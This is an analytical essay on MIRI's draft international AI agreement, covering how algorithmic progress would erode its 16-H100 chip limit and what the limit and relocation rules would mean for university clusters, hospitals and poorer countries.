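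On average, models' scores on the scale rose 0.168 points each time training computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.72). Frontier models' scores rose a further 0.297 points a year that computation didn't explain. That yearly gain equals the effect of multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so the FLOP needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

The weak point is the 0.168, which rests on 12 models. The three Llama families imply yearly rates of fivefold, fourfold and 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the third but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from onefold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

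The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training computation most efficiently when they were released, and finds a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 study largely left out, and it measures how quickly developers can match an ability that someone else has already achieved. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, agreed that threefold is too low for that kind of progress.

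There are good reasons to think 60-fold is too high. Newer models may do better on tests because developers tuned them to the tests, or because the questions leaked into their training data. Many also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. This last point only partly supports a lower figure for a chip limit, because someone with 16 chips can also run a model for longer on each question.

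Extending the higher rates very far gives implausible results. At 16-fold a year, a training run that takes two years now would take about four hours after three years of progress. But even seven months at that rate would use up the margin between MIRI's training ban and gpt-oss-120B. Threefold annual progress would use it up in 18 months.

Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* concludes that nearly all the evidence points to a several-fold annual fall in the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, and possibly a fall of tenfold or more. It also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. A negotiator would therefore have little basis for writing a threefold rather than a tenfold annual rate into an agreement.

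### Do small clusters benefit as much?

The formula assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements each cut the computation needed by less than twofold. Together they cut it 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold that multiplying their separate effects would predict. After adding other improvements from the literature, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold. Over 11 years, a 100-fold gain is about 1.5-fold a year.

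Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress in methods whose advantage grows with scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By extrapolation, it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. They conclude that progress has favoured developers with a lot of computing power.

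The 1.5-fold rate doesn't carry over to a limit on small holdings, because even a small holding can perform far more computation than the smallest scaling experiments used. Those experiments started at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in under a second. In two years the same chips could perform 100 million times as much, and even one RTX 5090 could reach about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The owner of 16 chips would therefore be working at a scale where the transformer's advantage is already large.

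Researchers also disagree about whether methods that improve with scale contribute much to algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found their contribution negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) supports Gundlach and colleagues' view, and considers an extreme case in which the available computation limits how much better methods can help. In that case, even a leap in methods produced by AI systems doing research would be of little help to someone with few chips.

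But the same paper offers another explanation, that developers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Under an agreement, anyone still working on AI would have a strong incentive to look for methods suited to small scale. The historical bias towards large developers, which would help keep a fixed limit low enough, might then disappear once the agreement was in force.

The computation used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain much of the measured algorithmic progress. If so, freezing the size of training runs would slow that progress even without a ban on research, a more hopeful prospect for MIRI.

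### What a research ban would change

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training computation will not pause AI development by itself, because data and algorithms would keep improving. By Ho and colleagues' figures, frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training computation frozen, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 points a year, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 points a year, the same gap would take nearly two years to cross instead of one.

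Article VIII of MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the coalition's technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

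The chip limit depends heavily on this ban. Over a 20-year halt, methods could improve by no more than about 3.5 percent a year if the limit is to fall only from 16 to eight, MIRI's fallback figure. The ban would have to stop nearly all progress, since even a 1.5-fold improvement each year would require lowering the limit to eight within 20 months.

One objection is that useful experiments on algorithms need only a few chips. Gundlach and colleagues compared architectures using models with no more than 29 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Leading models are thousands of times larger. Sixteen H100s could complete an experiment of 10¹⁸ FLOP in about a minute, and a limit on chips would not stop their owner from running thousands of such experiments.

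Small experiments can mislead, though. An influential 2020 study advised developers on how to divide computation between larger models and more data, but later researchers found the advice was wrong, partly because the study had used models that were too small. Someone limited to 16 chips would risk similar mistakes and might never learn which ideas work at scale. But the transformer was already better at the smallest sizes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so researchers could have seen the most important change of the period on very modest hardware. A chip limit makes research slower and less reliable, but it cannot enforce a ban on it.

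Enforcement would have to focus on people instead. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI also cites a centre established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. These measures seem feasible for a few thousand specialists, but they would be much harder to apply to the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, and hopeless for the millions with basic technical knowledge of AI.

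Sudden advances would be harder to plan for than steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery during the agreement would reduce the two-year delay to about 100 days. They also expect that better methods exist, since today's models need far more data to learn than humans do.

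### Models that people already have

The erosion formula applies to training a model from scratch, but a small owner can download one instead. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using published models that already exceed its training ban. With 16 H100s, an owner could reach its limit on post-training these models in 73 days.

Lowering the chip limit would do little to stop small owners from running strong models. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 120 GB at one byte per parameter, so it fits in the memory of two H100s. The limit would have to fall below two chips to prevent people from running such a model at full speed, and a limit that low would cover many other machines. Each year without an agreement also adds stronger models to the stock that small owners can keep.

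Published models could also speed up catch-up progress. Developers can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the computation spent on the stronger model would distort it. Under an agreement, people could use distillation to approach the best existing models with little computation, but it would help much less in surpassing them. The 60-fold figure is therefore more worrying for someone who wants to limit today's abilities than for MIRI, which mainly wants to prevent abilities that no model yet has.

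Research into running models well partly determines how far an owner could improve a published model without much further training. MIRI's draft is unclear on whether the ban covers this research. The notes to Article VIII include advances in inference (running a trained model), but the draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts.

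Scher and colleagues also judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance research towards superintelligence. Developers have since released more than a year of newer models. If a model that fits on 16 chips could do useful AI research, each small owner could have an automated research assistant, and the ban could no longer rely on watching a few thousand people.

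### Cheaper chips

As computing speed gets cheaper, more people can afford 16 H100-equivalents, but a training run on them takes just as long. If their price halved every two years (an assumed rate, for illustration), it would fall from about $500,000 in 2025 to about $62,000 by 2031.

Preserving the two-year delay would require lowering the limit as methods improve. But MIRI also intends the limit to spare hobbyists, which would require raising it as chips get cheaper.

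The two trends also compound to lower the cost of training a dangerous model. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around $1 million. After three years of threefold annual progress, the same capability would cost about $37,000 at unchanged chip prices, or about $13,000 with the assumed fall in chip prices. Most people who wanted to break the rules could then afford it, though they would still need the expertise.

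The draft has some defences against this. Article VIII would ban research into more efficient chips and better ways to make them, and Article VI would let the coalition's governing council cap the number of AI chips that factories produce each year. Both could slow the fall in prices or even reverse it.

### Who would lower the limit?

In MIRI's draft, the head of the coalition's technical body can lower the limit for 30 days, but keeping it lower requires approval from both the United States and China. Some of the evidence for lowering it would come from tests, under Article XIII, of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

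These tests can miss secret improvements. Because inspectors check the methods used in runs of that size, someone with a secret improvement would have good reason to use it on unmonitored chips, where nobody would test the result.

The need for approval creates a further problem, because the agreement weakens each year that the limit stays the same. If either government refuses to lower the limit, perhaps because it doubts the evidence or has many small owners to satisfy, the existing limit remains in force. The 30-day power suits a sudden discovery better than gradual progress, since threefold progress per year changes the right limit by only about 9 percent in a month.

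The agreement could instead schedule reductions, with the limit falling by a third every year unless both governments vote to stop it. Owners could plan for the change, and neither government could block it alone. But the schedule would need a rate, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ too much to determine one. If negotiators planned for 1.5-fold progress a year and methods improved threefold a year, the two-year delay would shrink to three months after three years.

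Negotiators could instead tie each reduction to a capability trigger, such as a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP passing a test that earlier models of its size had failed. Reductions would then depend on what models can do rather than on a forecast, but the measurements are noisy. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress and found that their method could detect it within two or three months under realistic conditions. In simulations where the pace hadn't changed, the method raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. Detection would probably be slower under an agreement because there would be fewer new models to test.

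Finke examines the opposite decision, when to raise the limits. He compares seven kinds of condition, including a fixed expiry date, a period without AI incidents and progress in safety research. He rates progress in safety and preparedness highest for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A fixed date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safer. None of the weapons and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty.

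He recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

If the limits stayed fixed for the first five years while algorithmic progress made training three times as efficient each year, the agreement would allow 243 times as much effective training at the end as at the start. Even if efficiency grew only 1.5-fold each year, it would allow 7.6 times as much. The agreement would in effect have loosened substantially before anyone had proposed a condition for relaxing it. A five-year term therefore needs a rule for tightening the limits as well as one for relaxing them.

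Each reduction would also take time to enforce. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the limit would halve about every 230 days, and authorities would have to find a new group of smaller owners each time. MIRI's staged timetable allows two years just to register everyone with more than 16 chips, and by then the limit should already have fallen below two chips.

### Where lowering stops being practical

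The first obstacle is detection, since Scher considers clusters of fewer than eight H100-equivalents effectively undetectable. A government could lower the limit further but would depend mostly on owners to report themselves.

The next obstacle is the power of individual machines. A single Blackwell chip would exceed a limit of two H100-equivalents, a computer with three RTX 5090 cards would exceed a limit of one, and one gaming card would exceed a limit of 0.4. If the limit were lowered to match threefold annual progress, it would fall from 16 to 0.4 in a little over three years, or from 101 to 0.4 in five. Consumer hardware is also improving, so ordinary computers would exceed the limit sooner than these figures suggest.

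Scher and colleagues don't want to lower the limit to the level of consumer computers, even if the formula implies it. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and say that trying would be morally undesirable. They rely on the research ban to keep the limit from falling that low, and they would extend the ban to consumer hardware designed for efficient AI training if such hardware threatened verification.

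## Which legitimate users would a low limit affect?

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would affect almost no individuals, but it would cover many of the clusters that universities share among their researchers. Most academics use no more than eight chips at a time, but those chips are often part of a cluster of dozens or hundreds. Under MIRI's draft, every chip in the cluster counts toward the limit, whoever is using it.

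### How many chips people have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four graphics processors (GPUs) for days at a time, and some of the best-supplied respondents could use eight to 16. Many of these were gaming or workstation cards, and only 10 percent of respondents could use any H100s. Even 16 A100s have only about as much computing power as five H100s.

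The survey was small and recruited people by word of mouth and social media, but published papers give a similar picture. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing for *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. About half of the 2025 papers gave no usable count of GPUs. Of those that did, 11.7 percent used nine or more. The median combined speed was 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to four A100s or 1.3 H100s.

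Both studies measure what one person or project uses. An older survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), asked how many GPUs people had access to, which is a closer measure of cluster size. Of the 229 who answered, 62 percent had access to fewer than eight GPUs, 13 percent to more than 22, and 7 percent to more than 100.

Several universities publish what their clusters contain. Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan installed one with 24 H100s in September 2025. The University of Chicago's *AI Cluster* page lists 14 H100s for computer science research, which would be under the limit by themselves, but it also lists 144 slower cards. UMass' *gpu summary* lists the chips in Unity, a cluster that several universities share. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes an academic cluster with 880 GPUs of several generations.

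Some of these clusters serve people far from frontier AI. The University of South Carolina is expanding its cluster partly to support AI training for underserved institutions across the state, according to *Hyperion* (2026). The expansion would take it from about 14 H100-equivalents to about 29. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a cluster in Graz, Austria, with about 14 H100-equivalents. This cluster is under the speed limit, but its 12 H200s have 1,692 GB of memory in total, more than the 1,280 GB that MIRI's revised draft allows.

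The conversions below use NVIDIA's 16-bit speeds.

| Cluster | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humanities, Graz | 12 H200s and 8 others | About 14 | 8; also 16, by memory |
| Nazarbayev University | 24 H100s | 24 | 8 and 16 |
| University of South Carolina, after expansion | 88 V100s, 44 A100s, 4 H100s | About 29 | 8 and 16 |
| Computer science, Chicago | 14 H100s, 52 L40S cards, 92 A40s | About 47 | 8 and 16 |
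| Unity | 132 A100s, 72 L40S cards, 4 H100s and others | At least 72 | 8 and 16, possibly 100 |
| Unnamed academic cluster | 880 GPUs | Probably several hundred | 8, 16 and 100 |
| Shared Swiss university system | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 8, 16, 100 and 1,000 |

The table covers only clusters whose owners chose to describe them, so it can't show what share of universities would exceed each limit. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found 87 clusters at German academic institutions, but it sorts them by their number of ordinary processor cores rather than AI chips. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* shows that cloud companies and AI developers own most of the recent large systems. Its sources are papers, news reports and lists of supercomputers, which tend to miss small owners. Scher and colleagues plot how quickly authorities could register clusters of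 each size, but they estimate the number of small clusters by extending a curve fitted to data on AI supercomputers.

None of these sources counts the start-ups, hospitals, film studios or weather centres that hold more than 16 H100-equivalents, but the rules make some cases clear. MIRI's draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, which would include those at weather and physics centres. A film studio would exceed the limit with its 38th RTX 5090 graphics card, and a start-up with its third eight-chip H100 server.

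### Gaming cards and laptops

MIRI argues in its notes on If Anyone Builds It that hardly any hobbyists own $500,000 worth of H100s. This is convincing about individuals, but it doesn't address the universities in the table.

Readers discussing the philosopher William MacAskill's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book disputed a related claim. The book's online material had described AI chips as tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, meaning ordinary consumer processors. Critics replied that the fair comparison was with consumer graphics cards, because owners of those cards would reach the limit first. One critic argued that the main difference between an H100 and an RTX 5080 was memory, 80 GB against 16 GB, but then accepted that the H100 is also much faster at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

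The critics were right that graphics cards are much closer to an H100. The newer RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 H100s under MIRI's formula, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* equates 100 high-end gaming cards from an earlier generation with 33 H100s. A MIRI author who helped write the disputed passage agreed that the gap was probably less than tenfold.

The author still defended the comparison with ordinary computers, because the question was how much of a burden the treaty would impose. In the author's view, banning the best consumer graphics cards would be tolerable, but banning consumer laptops would be very burdensome or impossible. The author guessed that an H100 is between three and 300 times better than most laptops at AI tasks, but knew of no good published measurement.

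A limit of 16, or even eight, would not result in either ban. Someone could keep 37 RTX 5090s under a limit of 16, or 18 under a limit of eight. The reply matters more if the limit falls as algorithms improve, because high-end graphics cards would exceed it years before most laptops did.

The agreement could also affect small owners sooner because of how it classifies chips. The MIRI author expected desktop cards marketed for AI to count as AI chips, and Article VI, read literally, would keep new AI chips from reaching small owners. For someone who wants to buy one such card, that classification could matter more than the limit.

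### What owners above the limit would have to do

Under MIRI's draft, the consequences depend on cluster size. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay in place and in private hands if the owner could add enough security and monitoring. For smaller clusters, the notes to Article V say only that a move to a larger data centre, with remote access for the owner, "may be necessary". However, an appendix requires clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move, and sets no default for those between 1,000 and 10,000.

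Inside a monitored facility, the coalition's technical body could limit the chips' speed, number formats, and connections to each other.

MIRI's comparison of remote use with cloud computing is most persuasive for shared university clusters. Their users already log in remotely, so they might notice little beyond an interruption during the move. A small laboratory that runs its own servers would give up more control.

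### A laboratory with three servers

A university laboratory with three eight-chip H100 servers would have 24 chips, which would have cost about $750,000 in 2025 and draw about 24 kW. Nazarbayev University has 24 H100s in six four-chip servers.

With a limit of 16, the laboratory would be eight chips over, so the university would have to declare all 24, and under the appendix's rule they would move to a monitored facility. If the limit were about 100, as in *A Narrow Path*, the laboratory would have nothing to declare and could buy nine more servers before it needed a licence. With a limit of 1,000, it could buy 122 more. The laboratory would therefore benefit far more from an increase from 16 to 100 than from a further increase to 1,000, which would give it almost no additional benefit.

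Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments might have to build more data centre capacity before consolidating every cluster, so the laboratory could face a long wait or temporarily lose the use of its chips.

Some experiments would also need approval, such as repeating the training of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model from 2023. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. With 6.9 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, that comes to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, just above MIRI's approval threshold. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that eight H100s could repeat the training in 32 days, so 24 might do it in about 11. The laboratory would need American and Chinese approval before starting. A laboratory with only eight chips would need the same approval, even though its chips would be unmonitored.

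**Confidentiality.** To get that approval, the laboratory would have to show officials all its training code and data. Inspectors would view the data under supervision, with their access logged, and could not take storage devices away. Scher and colleagues intend these safeguards to protect health records, trade secrets and bank data. A start-up whose data is its main asset might still object to showing it to two governments, one of which may support its competitors.

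**Data that may not leave a site.** Those safeguards limit what inspectors can do with data, but they don't help a hospital whose rules keep patient records in its own building, because it could not use the relocated chips on those records. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes a workshop where a participant pointed out that researchers already have trouble sharing health data. MIRI's draft allows lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites, but it defines sensitivity in terms of national security, so hospitals would need a separate clause.

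Scher and colleagues suggest cheap electricity as an inducement to move chips. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 24 H100s all year would use about $21,000 of electricity, or 3 percent of what the chips cost. Free electricity would help, but it might not cover the cost of moving and hosting the chips. Governments could also buy the chips, but the laboratory would then have to rent computing time, which is usually more expensive. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, an eight-chip A100 server in 2024 cost less than $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Of the academics they surveyed, 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing.

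Laboratories also use these chips for science other than AI. AI dominates GPU use at most of the Australian institutions in *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025), but their GPUs also support computational chemistry, molecular dynamics and astronomy. MIRI's limit would count those chips because somebody could use them for AI.

The monitoring could interfere with this work. Slowing the connections between chips makes large training runs impractical, but it would also slow large simulations whose parts constantly exchange results. A restriction on number formats might work better, because many simulations need more precise numbers than AI training does. That would suit chips that run only simulations, but a cluster shared with AI training would need to switch the restriction on and off.

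The draft also asks countries to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. University clusters commonly mix the two. Nazarbayev University's cluster, for example, has 10 machines with ordinary processors and six with H100s. Scher and colleagues accept that separating them might not be worth the inconvenience.

### Surveillance

A lower limit gives the authorities reason to look in more places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that to verify how people use tens of AI chips, inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling 100 gaming cards. Ordinary people buy those cards, and a government could use records from these checks for other purposes.

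Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. They also point out that governments already station inspectors in private businesses. Each commercial nuclear plant in the United States has two resident inspectors, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without inspectors present.

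The comparison with superintelligence is a reason to have an agreement, but not a reason to set the limit at 16 chips rather than 1,000. The precedents fit large data centres better than university laboratories, where inspectors would see unpublished research. A more direct reply is that, under the draft, governments would be asked to monitor only sales above one H100-equivalent. Few gamers buy the three RTX 5090s it would take to exceed that threshold, so a government could keep most consumers out of its records if the law held it to the threshold. Scher and colleagues also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight. These would help, but the draft would need to make them binding.

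### Concentration of computing power

Moving small clusters into large facilities would put more chips under the physical control of a few operators. A start-up might have to keep its servers in a building that belongs to a competitor. Computing power is already concentrated. In the 2023 survey, 15 of the 229 researchers had access to 86 percent of the GPUs. In Australia, four research institutions hold about 74 percent of the sector's GPU capacity.

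The best reply is that the agreement would prevent the training of new frontier models, which is the most valuable use of a very large cluster, so owning such a cluster would give an operator less power. Governments could also let universities host the relocated chips so that small owners would not depend on cloud companies.

Some evidence suggests that researchers can do influential work without much hardware. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the total computing power but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of just 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. These are correlations, and citations don't capture experiments that researchers never attempted. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction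 with their institution's computing at three out of five or lower. The citation findings offer some reassurance that a laboratory could still do influential work with fewer chips, but they don't address the loss of control over the chips it has.

### Poorer countries

The same rule could affect countries very differently. A Swiss respondent to the 2024 survey was expecting a shared system of 10,000 H100s, which might qualify to stay in place. A respondent in Oman said GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East. A country whose clusters all have fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have no site that could stay open by default, so it would have to build a monitored facility or send its chips abroad, where another government could cut off access.

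MIRI's draft could make this harder. It suggests that inspectors be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and it lets the technical body order countries to use fewer sites. The United States and China, which have far more computing power than most countries, would control the governing council at first.

A supporter could reply that AI chips are already distributed very unequally and that an agreement could improve this. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure to encourage them to join, and their staged plan includes shared resources for countries without full AI programmes of their own. Even modest remote access would help a university with no AI chips. Nazarbayev University might see it differently, since it already has 24 H100s and would give up control of them in return for promised access.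 The objection therefore seems strongest for countries that have begun to build small clusters, and an agreement could answer much of it by letting each country keep at least one monitored facility.

### Ways to reduce the burden

A licence for small users could let owners of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents declare their chips and keep them in place. Inspectors would visit and check records of what the chips had computed. Hospitals could keep patient data on site. An undeclared cluster would still be a clear breach.

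The difficulty is that inspectors might have to visit often. Under MIRI's assumptions about speed, 24 H100s would take 16 months to reach the threshold for the ban on new training but only 49 days to reach the post-training limit. A cluster of 100 would take about a quarter as long to reach each, so annual visits would be too rare unless the chips kept reliable records in between. The cost would also depend on the number of such clusters, and the literature above contains no estimate of that.

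MIRI's draft already lets the technical body make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. These exceptions apply only to the training rules, so a hospital with permission to train a medical model would still have to declare its chips and perhaps move them. Extending the exceptions to chip holdings would be risky, because chips used to analyse medical scans can also train language models. Inspectors would have to check what an exempt cluster was doing, which would remove much of the benefit of exempting it. It makes more sense to exempt chips with a technical restriction that makes them unsuitable for AI training.

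**Guaranteed remote access.** An agreement could promise every owner who moves chips access to the same amount of computing power, and offer some to people who own none. ACCESS, an American programme that gives researchers time on national computing systems, shows how this might work. It approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), it has served more than 2,000 institutions. But although access to these national systems was offered to everyone, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 percent of users and took about three-quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023.

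Queues are another problem. One academic in the 2024 survey reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines. At least 12 of the German clusters require most outside users to submit a proposal for peer review. A laboratory with its own servers can start an experiment the same day. To match that speed, a guarantee would have to reserve the laboratory's 24 chips for its own use and set a maximum time for any approval.

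Remote access seems better for most shared clusters, whose users already work that way, while licences seem better for hospitals and others whose data can't move. Raising the limit to 100 would relieve both groups with less paperwork, but an unmonitored owner could then reach MIRI's threshold for banned training in four months.
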